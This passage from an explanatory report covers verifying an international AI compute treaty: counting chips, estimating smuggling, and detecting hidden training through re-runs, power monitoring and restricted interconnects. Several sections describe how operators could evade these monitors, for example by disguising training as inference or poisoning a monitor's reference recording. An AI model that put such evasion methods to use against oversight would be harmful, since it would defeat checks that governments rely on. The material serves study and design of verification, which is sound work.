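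This kind of comparison depends on someone collecting the paperwork. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US Bureau of Industry and Security keep track of sales of American chips. The bureau lacks this information for chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make, so a treaty would also have to give inspectors access to Chinese production records.

At the data centre, inspectors could start work immediately if the host let them in, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They would count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. They would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips and 1% of them are missing. If inspectors choose 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that at least one is missing is:

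1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Inspectors would need to visit more than once, because a state could move chips after an inspection. Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling cases includes an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, even though the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

Inspectors would also have to watch owners dispose of worn-out chips. If a country with 2.8 million chips scrapped 1% of them each year, it would remove 28,000 from its count, and other governments would want proof that those chips no longer worked.

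### Chips that report where they are

The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that governments could verify compute by controlling the movement of chips, by changing their design, or both. One design change would let inspectors check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place would send the chip a message, the chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and the server would time the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 1,000 kilometres away.

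A reply to one server would not show which country the chip was in. Beijing is less than 1,000 kilometres from Seoul, for example, so inspectors would need the chip to reply to several servers to narrow down where it was. They would still learn only its general location, which a government might find easier to accept than foreign inspectors inside its data centres.

The method would work only for new chips or for old ones fitted with an extra processor. Scher and Thiergart also think chips probably need better protection against tampering first, because the system depends on the key staying secret. For now, physical inspection is the safer choice.

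### What satellites and electricity use can show

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs large cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100e draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but its cooling towers would be far bigger than an ordinary building of that size needs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software detected every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

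That is a small sample for such an important threshold, and intelligence agencies may be able to see more than the researchers did. But small data centres would still be hard to distinguish from many other commercial buildings, because they use the same kinds of cooling equipment.

Electricity records could help confirm that a building in a satellite image is a data centre. Data centres draw a lot of power day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use less at night. However, smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. Power records can therefore help inspectors decide which sites to visit, but they can't show how many AI chips a site holds.

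There might be few enough large sites for inspectors to check them one by one. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten was that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide were above 10 megawatts, although it probably missed many in China. By the same estimate, 10,000 to 30,000 were above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100e.

A government could search satellite images without another country's permission, but it would usually need that country's help to get electricity records. Neither method can rule out a site that a government is determined to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding even a site with 100,000 H100e would be possible, though difficult.

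### Which methods are ready?

Seven of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of where chips are. Only three include inspections at chip factories, and only two include efforts to detect illegal trade. More of the proposals should include these two measures, because they could reveal chips missing from the registry.

| Method | What it can count or find | Ready? |
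|---|---|---|
| Records and inspections at factories and packaging plants | New chips | Yes, if the host governments cooperate |
| Sales and customs records | Chips in legal trade | Yes, but they may not show where chips went next |
| Inspections and cameras at data centres | Declared chips | Yes, with physical access |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10,000 H100e | Yes, if nobody is hiding them |
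| Location signals from chips | New or refitted chips | No, they need better security |
| Searches for small undeclared sites | Hidden chips | No reliable method yet |

The "yes" answers concern only technology. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, any of which might stop an inspectorate before it reached its technical limits.

If the controls on new chips worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips mainly at the start of a treaty, because no more could be added to the hidden stock and those already in it would age. It would therefore make sense to start counting new chips well before governments agreed on quotas, since each year of records would leave inspectors fewer recent chips to trace later.

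### How well can outsiders count today?

Outsiders know much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips (apparently measured in H100 equivalents) to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had located data centres containing only 15% of the total, although it had looked only for the largest sites.

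Of the 4.5 million chips with no named owner, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China. The rest belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of them, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of the world's total.

ChinaTalk published the two most careful public estimates of China's chip stock in April 2026. One analyst added up the supply of chips from every source, and another worked backwards from the compute needed to train and run China's AI models. They compared results only after finishing, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Both estimates include chips rented abroad.

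The two estimates agree, which is encouraging, but the number is less certain than that suggests, because two rough estimates can match partly by luck. The supply estimate has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e, and ChinaTalk is confident in the total only to within an order of magnitude.

The supply estimate is much more precise for some chips than for others:

| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
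|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad | about 1.9 million (the remainder) | not separately given here |

The central estimates in the first two rows are almost equal, but the range for smuggled chips is more than six times as wide. Legal purchases are easier to count because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. If an inspectorate could see the records of Chinese chip makers and foreign cloud companies, it might be able to count much of the last row as precisely as legal purchases.

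Estimates of the gap in AI computing power also vary widely. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, while Epoch AI's figures from customs records imply a ratio of about seven. The sources may differ in how they treat rented and smuggled chips. Negotiators who wanted to base quotas on existing stock would have to settle such differences first, because a ratio of seven would give China 12.5% of a two-country total and a ratio of 16 would give it about 6%.

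### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Smuggling is the largest test so far of whether a government can track chips by regulating their sale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling. Their reports suggested that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. Singapore authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

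Epoch AI made two estimates. On the supply side, it added up publicly alleged cases of chips leaving legal trade, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100e through 2025. It also multiplied the estimated number of dealers inside China by how much each one sold, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two estimates gave an overall median of 660,000 H100e.

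The alleged cases alone add up to nearly 300,000 H100e, but about nine-tenths of that comes from two of them. One is Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the alleged cases.

The largest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all chip smuggling, but thinks the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. It bases these estimates partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a good guide to the chip trade.

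Epoch AI's result is close to those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, but the three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method to estimate the Chinese market. If CNAS misjudged the number of dealers, all three could be wrong in the same direction.

A treaty might make such chips easier to find, because Beijing could require dealers to report past sales. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers have been able to advertise openly, and journalists have interviewed some of them. But Beijing would have less reason to help if every chip the dealers reported counted against its quota.

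### What a published model reveals about chips

In November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found that it could often tell what type of Nvidia chip a developer used by examining the finished model. The method relies on the random-looking starting values that a developer gives a model before training. A chip divides the task of generating these values among its processor cores. The number of cores affects the pattern of the values, and traces of that pattern survive training.

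Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 of these cores. The newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*. The researchers recreated the starting values for different numbers of cores and compared them with published models. Six models released since April 2026 by four Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, matched Blackwell chips, which exporters cannot send to China without a US licence.

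The researchers tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. They also rebuilt some starting values on real chips. For one DeepSeek model, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 rows of numbers exactly and an H100 did not, the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reports.

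This is strong evidence about the type of chip that created the starting values, but weaker evidence about the rest of the training, which could have used other chips. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke export rules. The companies may have rented the chips abroad. The method also works only on models whose developers publish the weights (the model's internal numbers).

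The method also cannot produce a reliable count. The researchers estimate that five of the main training runs used around 12,000 Blackwell chips in total, but this depends on assumptions about the length and efficiency of training, and they are not confident in it. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that would be about 30,000 H100e, or roughly 1% of ChinaTalk's total for China.

Inspectors could still use the method to check a declaration. If a country declared no Blackwell chips at home or abroad but one of its companies published a model with a Blackwell pattern, inspectors would have grounds to ask its government for an explanation.

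### Could inspectors trace 98.5% of existing chips?

Plan A, a proposal for a US-China deal, estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most chips are in giant data centres, which would be hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power plant can supply. Investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

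The estimate assumes far more access than outsiders have today. Nvidia's confidential customer records could probably settle many of the cases that puzzle Epoch AI, so it is reasonable to expect a joint inspectorate to account for more than the roughly 95% of chips implied by Koopmanschap and Barten's rough figure of a million unaccounted for. But nobody has tried this, and the two governments would have to let each other inspect their companies' records.

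Smuggling has also shown that customer records can identify a buyer who no longer has the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled, about 3% of the world's stock. If investigators found less than half of those chips, they would miss the 98.5% target even if they found all the others.

A worldwide average could also hide a much larger gap in one country. If inspectors traced 98.5% of 20.2 million H100e, about 300,000 would still be missing. If all of those were in China, they would equal nearly 11% of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate for China. Astral Codex Ten says the United States could be confident of locating at least 98.5% of China's own chips. That is a much stronger claim than the same percentage worldwide, because smuggled chips are concentrated in China.

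Plan A allows for an incomplete count. It assumes that China would hide the remaining 1.5% and use it to build the most dangerous military AI it could. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, and the deal is meant to achieve its aims before then. A treaty that banned much smaller training runs would need a more complete count.

### How accurate must the count be?

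One percent of China's estimated 2.8 million H100e is 28,000. To see what a hidden stock of that size could do, divide the treaty's ceiling on training by the combined speed of the chips. For 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed, that gives:

28,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s

10^24 ÷ (1.1 × 10^19) ≈ 90,000 seconds, or about 25 hours

At the same speed, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 17 months. Four of the eight proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set a strict ceiling on training, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The last two columns of the next table give the smallest hidden stock that could reach each ceiling in a year.

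| Ceiling (FLOP) | Time with 28,000 H100e | H100e needed to reach it in a year | Share of 2.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 25 hours | 80 | 0.003% |
| 10^25 | 10 days | 800 | 0.03% |
| 10^26 | 3.4 months | 8,000 | 0.3% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 17 months | 40,000 | 1.4% |
| 10^27 | 34 months | 80,000 | 2.9% |

If governments wanted at least a year to discover a forbidden run, a ceiling of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would allow inspectors to miss about 1.4% of China's chips. Plan A suggests that a miss rate close to that is possible. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow them to miss only 80 chips in 2.8 million.

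An inspectorate is unlikely to be able to confirm that fewer than 80 chips are missing. Suppose it had a complete list of serial numbers from the factories and tried to locate a random sample of the chips on it. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were missing, it would have to find every chip in a sample of about 300. To be equally confident that fewer than 80 were missing, it would have to find every chip in a sample of about 105,000, and a single chip lost in a warehouse could spoil the result.

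Satellite imagery is also much more useful for verifying a high ceiling than a low one. A site with 10,000 H100e, about the smallest that inspectors can reliably recognise from satellite images, would need four years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP but only three days to perform 10^24. With the lower ceiling, inspectors would therefore have to rely much more on informants and on controlling chips from the factory onwards.

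These calculations assume that all the hidden chips work together efficiently, which is hard to achieve without a purpose-built data centre. They also leave out the time needed to assemble staff, data and software. However, newer methods might reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so the figures are most useful as a guide to how the required accuracy changes with the ceiling.

A quota on a country's total stock would require a much less precise count than a ban on medium-sized training runs. If China's quota were 2.8 million H100e and it held 28,000 more, its total would be 1% too high. The world's stock of AI compute has recently grown by 1% every three days. Even a 5% error would matter less to the balance between two countries than a few weeks' difference in when they bought their chips. Inspectors could therefore probably verify such a quota long before they could verify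 the ban.

### Why small clusters complicate the count

If a country had 2.8 million H100e, inspectors would have 280 sites to visit if each held 10,000, but 28,000 if each held 100, and many of the smaller sites would be in ordinary offices and university buildings. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips rather than search for data centres. A factory can record a chip's serial number whether the chip ends up in a large data centre or a small laboratory.

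Small clusters matter more as developers get better at distributed training, in which computers in different places train one model together over a network. An inspector who judged each site separately could conclude that all of them were harmless and miss what they could do together. Scher and Thiergart warn that a treaty may have to monitor even fairly small data centres for this reason.

MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of clusters faster than 16 H100s. It treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same task over a network. The treaty would therefore prohibit distributed training among unregistered clusters, but inspectors might not be able to tell that separate clusters were working together.

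MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how the institute simulated such training and then tightened the definition of a cluster that must be registered. The definition now also covers any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory matters because the chips have to hold the model and the data for each training step. An H200 is no faster than an H100 at its peak but has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an unregistered cluster can now have only nine H200s, down from 16.

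MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered clusters and would require five times as many sites. The project would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. MIRI thinks at least one person would probably reveal the project, particularly if the treaty protected and rewarded informants. Its forecast comes from a simulation that extends published results to much larger networks than anyone has built, so the exact figures are uncertain.

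Experience so far suggests that scattered computers are a limited threat. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A treaty could therefore leave ordinary devices out of the count for now.

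The number of small clusters inspectors have to count depends mostly on the ceiling. A cluster of 1,000 H100e would need 40 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so if that were the ceiling, universities and small companies might only have to report the chips they owned. If the ceiling were 10^24 FLOP, the same cluster could complete a forbidden run in about a month, and inspectors would have to watch it closely.

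## How could inspectors check what the chips are used for?

Counting chips is enough to verify a limit on how many chips a country holds, but not a limit on training or on military use. A declared site with 10,000 H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, assuming 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip count would be the same whether the operator used all of that to answer customers' questions or to complete ten training runs at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

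In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that operators declare what they used their chips for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work happened and obeyed the rules, and that the same chips did nothing else. The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. The few hundred chips that an army might need to run a copied model fall well below that scale.

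### Re-running declared work

Training changes the numbers inside a model in small steps. An operator can save a copy of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code it used in between. To check the training between two copies, an inspector starts from the first, repeats the steps and compares the result with the second. To check inference, the inspector gives the model the same input and compares the outputs.

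The operator must not be able to alter its records after learning which segments the inspector has picked. To prevent this, it can hand over a hash of each record in advance, a short digital fingerprint that no longer matches if the record is changed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a system for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The checker first confirms that the stored records match their hashes, then repeats small blocks of the computation.

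Until recently it was unclear how closely a re-run of honestly reported work would match the original. Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), these differences can build up over a run until two correct computations produce different models. Inspectors could accept approximate matches, but a cheater could then hide messages or extra work within the permitted error.

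Experiments in 2026 largely solved this problem for small models. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 H100s over about four weeks. Anyone can repeat any step of the training on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same digits. But training was about five times slower than it would have been with well-optimised software, and the whole run used only about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports a method that made fine-tuning only 9% to 13% slower. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, its re-runs exactly matched all 2,100 steps checked.

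Inspectors may be able to check inference without slowing it down. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the results of ordinary inference software can be reproduced, except for a few routines, if the operator records the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the chip was handling at once. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector might not need the same chips as the operator.

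Whoever re-runs a computation needs the model, code and data, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The work would therefore have to happen on computers that both sides trust.

### How many segments would inspectors need?

Suppose the site with 10,000 H100s reports a total of 10^25 FLOP for the month and divides its records into 100,000 segments. Each segment is about 10^20 FLOP, or three days' work for one chip. The operator has secretly used some of the month for a forbidden run, and has invented records to fill the gap. If *f* is the share of segments that are false and the inspector re-runs *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment follows from the same calculation as for missing chips:

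1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Segments re-run | 10% false (10^24 FLOP hidden) | 1% false (10^23 hidden) | 0.1% false (10^22 hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Inspectors would very probably detect a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP by re-running 30 segments, which would take 100 trusted H100s less than a day. To detect a run of 10^22 FLOP, the size at which MIRI's draft begins to require approval, they would need to re-run 3,000 segments, which would take 300 chips a month.

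The number of records inspectors need to check depends on the share that are false, not on the total number. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would detect 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence at a site of any size. But a forbidden run of a given size is a smaller share of a bigger site's work. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be 1% of the month's total, so inspectors would have to re-run 300 segments instead of 30.

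Cheating a little each month is also risky. If the operator falsified 0.1% of its records every month and inspectors re-ran 300 segments each time, they would have a 26% chance of catching it in any one month and a 97% chance of catching it at least once over a year.

These figures hold only if a false segment always fails the test. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fake records of training it never did, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. More simply, an operator could leave the forbidden run out of its declaration and claim that the chips were idle, or that the declared work took longer than it did. Every declared segment would then match, so inspectors also need an independent measurement of how hard the chips were working.

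### Telling training from inference by power

Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls regularly. Power use during inference is less regular because requests arrive and finish at different times.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried to disguise training as inference. The best disguise mixed small updates to the model into a stream of ordinary inference, and cut detection to between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during each update raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by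 28% to 69%.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training from readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and power. Their accuracy was 98.2% across nine types of chip, but only 43% to 87% in the hardest cases of disguised training. The method needs no new sensors, but an operator who controls the software could fake the readings unless the hardware prevented it.

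Inspectors might do better to learn what the declared work looks like in a chip's supply current and investigate anything that differs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on one H200 running a small model. The monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine or filter the alarms before investigating.

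The reference recording is also open to sabotage. Kimpson found that secretly adding about 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold could stop the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training. The monitor would raise no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspectors would have no reason to suspect a fault. They would need to be present when the operator made the recording, and to test the monitor afterwards with training that closely resembled the declared work.

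A single power meter for a whole data centre would be much easier to install than a sensor on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that took at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight disguises, only drastically varying the amount of work in each training step defeated it. This hid up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. Training a small model to the same standard with this disguise also took roughly two to four times as much compute. Nobody has tried the method on measured power from a real site, and other work with a similar rhythm could trigger false alarms.

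Power is a much poorer guide to how much computing took place, because the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers involved, their length and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured this on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's maximum output in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work could use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. Inspectors could lower the limit to 5.9% by imposing extra restrictions on the operator and re-running the declared work under observed conditions.

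If the same 5.9% applied to the site with 10,000 H100s, the operator could still hide about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a month. That is enough to exceed MIRI's ceiling, but reaching 10^26 FLOP at that rate would take more than five years. Power readings, like the chip count, are far more useful for enforcing a high ceiling than a low one.

These measurements can also expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered the structure of AI models, and even users' text, from various physical signals. A meter on the building's main power supply should reveal much less than a fast sensor on each chip.

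### Watching or restricting the links between chips

When many chips train one model, they exchange huge sets of numbers. Inspectors could tap the network cables, record a random sample of the traffic and compare it with what the declared work should produce. This could reveal false declarations and large undeclared jobs. However, the samples would contain sensitive data, so someone would have to analyse them on trusted machines.

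Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between chips instead. An operator could keep fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The groups could still serve customers but could hardly train a large model together. A full set of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. A connection of one megabyte per second would need more than two days to send it once, yet could carry about 250,000 tokens of text every second.

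Scher and Thiergart think operators could restrict the links between chips with minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a cable, but they would not need to see any code. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include restrictions on links and only three include re-running declared work.

The restriction does not prevent training within a single group of chips. At 40% of peak speed, a group of 128 H100s would take seven and a half months to perform 10^24 FLOP, and more than 60 years to perform 10^26. The same chips could fine-tune an existing model much sooner. Distributed training methods that need less communication between groups would also weaken the restriction.

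### Chips that keep their own records

In principle, the chips themselves could provide the most complete evidence. A feature called secure boot is supposed to let a chip run only approved system software. That software could keep a log and sign a certificate stating which code and data had produced a model. Another feature, confidential computing, lets a program run on data that even the machine's owner cannot read, so an inspector could test a model without taking a copy of it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

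A test between willing partners is much easier than one between rivals. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips could withstand a determined state. In 2020, for instance, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. China would also have to trust features designed in the United States, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws in chips they have already sold, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's version of confidential computing did not yet work for jobs that use many chips together, which include all frontier training.

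### Sealed and jointly inspected equipment

Separate devices could monitor the chips, so the chips would not have to be replaced. In one design, a secure processor sits beside each AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The two share an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips.

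Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would record a hash of all traffic in and out, and inspectors could later demand the original data behind any hash and have someone re-run the work. The device would also scramble message timing and other details that an operator could use to smuggle out information. This would make a secretly trained model hard to send out over the network, but it would not prevent the training itself. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

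The main attraction of this design is that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the operator can check that inspectors receive only the correct hashes. The device has not been built yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

Re-running and testing would take place in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that each side secures against the other. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, and the host would control the building, supervise the staff and limit what information could leave. Building a sealed room is not especially difficult, but each side would have to be convinced that the other had not hidden a transmitter in a wall or a back door in a chip.

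### Interviews and whistleblowers

A treaty could protect and reward staff who reported violations, and could let inspectors interview them. Neither measure needs new technology, and both are among the few methods that could reveal why someone was using the chips. A power meter gives the same reading for a targeting system and a shopping assistant, but an engineer may know that the customer is an air force.

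How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of 50 people had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. With ten people, it would be 18%. A government could choose its most loyal staff for a secret project and threaten their families, so the true chances might be much lower. Governments would also worry that interviews could expose legitimate secrets. Baker and colleagues favour confidential reporting on narrowly defined subjects, and warn that better lie detectors could be abused.

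Intelligence agencies could look for violations without the other side's permission, by intercepting messages or recruiting informants. But showing the evidence to other parties would often reveal how the agencies got it.

### The six layers

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers:

| Layer | Evidence | What might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each job | A flaw or back door in the chip |
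| Network taps | Data passing between chips | A compromised tap or a hidden cable |
| Power and other sensors, with re-running | Physical readings and repeated results | Disguised work or faked records |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | A small or loyal team |
| Interviews | Answers that conflict | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepts and informants | Good counter-intelligence |

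Each complete layer is meant to be able to verify a treaty by itself, including the search for hidden sites. The layers rely on different things so that if one fails, the others still work. Someone who exploits a flaw in Nvidia's secure boot could still be caught through the meter on the power cable or the engineers who know about the project. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time.

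In practice the layers are only partly independent. Taps and sensors both depend on access to the site and may share the same trusted cluster. Whistleblowing and interviews are both less effective when a project needs only a few people. If a government expelled all foreign inspectors, several layers would fail at once, although the expulsion would itself be a warning.

A cheat would also look for the weakest part of each layer, so Baker and colleagues judge a layer by whichever of its tasks is easiest to evade. For example, even perfect re-running of declared work achieves little if the operator can do undeclared work on the same chips.

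### How ready are these methods?

According to the RAND paper, whistleblower programmes are ready to use and interviews and intelligence nearly are, but states will probably be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin study also published in July 2025, that rules about computing in data centres were not yet verifiable but would be after five years of serious effort.

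Koopmanschap and Barten, writing a year later, sound more confident. They think inspectors, cameras, sensors, chip features and re-running would together be enough to control the sites that inspectors know about. But their test is easier to meet, because it counts switching a site off as the last resort. Inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power, which would be enough to enforce a halt. Most quotas, however, are supposed to let data centres keep working, so the less confident judgement by Harack and colleagues is the relevant one for them.

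The experiments of 2026 have made the five-year estimate look more plausible. In 2025, Baker and colleagues described re-running as a way to check that results approximately matched, and exact matches are now possible for small models. But the largest of these training runs used 48 chips, and the power tests on real hardware used no more than eight at a time, while frontier training uses tens of thousands. The test operators were also far less resourceful than a state would be. Kimpson, for example, did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat the monitor. A demonstration data centre, with one team trying to cheat and another trying to catch it, would probably teach negotiators more than further tests on single chips.

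### Military sites

Harack and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might still have to cover it. The operator's records at a site doing this work could include lists of targets, intercepted messages and weaknesses in the military's own systems. Even power-meter readings could reveal too much, since a sudden rise in computing might warn a rival of an attack. Most governments would refuse to share either the records or the readings.

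Inspectors could try to confirm a claim about chip use without seeing the underlying records. A military operator could provide hashes of its records, then bring a random sample to a trusted cluster, where an agreed program would re-run the work and report only "pass" or "fail". The host could examine the program in advance and confirm that no other information left the room. Inspectors should keep some test questions secret so that the host can't prepare the answers. They would still learn little from the replies, because each is a single word.

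A more elegant method, the zero-knowledge proof, shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the input, but it is still too slow for this purpose. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with billions of parameters. Their faster alternative checks a few random entries in a committed record of the computation, but it reveals those entries to the checker, which an army might be less willing to accept than a company would.

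Arms inspectors can compare an object's radiation with that of a reference warhead, called a template, to check that the object is a real nuclear warhead without learning how it works. Kimpson likens the recording of declared work to such a template. A military site could record the power pattern of its permitted inference, and a monitor could later report only whether the chips' power use still matched it. Inspectors would not need to know what the officers had asked the model. But they would need to be sure that the template was genuine, which is also the hardest part of warhead inspection.

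The host would also suspect that the inspectors' equipment could be used for spying. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine its design, which should be simple and public, and that the host take apart a random sample of the devices. As in nuclear inspections, the host's staff would accompany the inspectors everywhere.

If a treaty limits training, it may be easier to restrict what a military site can do than to inspect its secret work. Inspectors could count the chips and confirm that groups of 128 were connected to each other only by slow links, without looking at the software. An army could run copied models on such a site but could not train a frontier model there in any reasonable time. The treaty would also have to cap the total number of chips that each government could shield from software inspection in this way. Otherwise a government could declare a large commercial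 data centre to be a military base.

A limit on military use itself is much harder to verify, because the evidence is in the text that the army most wants to hide. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, inspectors could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree, partly because governments are protective of their weapons.

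## Does a compute limit still limit capability as data and algorithms improve?

Even if inspectors could check every chip and every job, a fixed limit on compute would constrain capability less over time, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Researchers describe this using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a developer needs only a third as many operations next year to train an equally good model, each of next year's operations counts as three of today's.

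If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, then:

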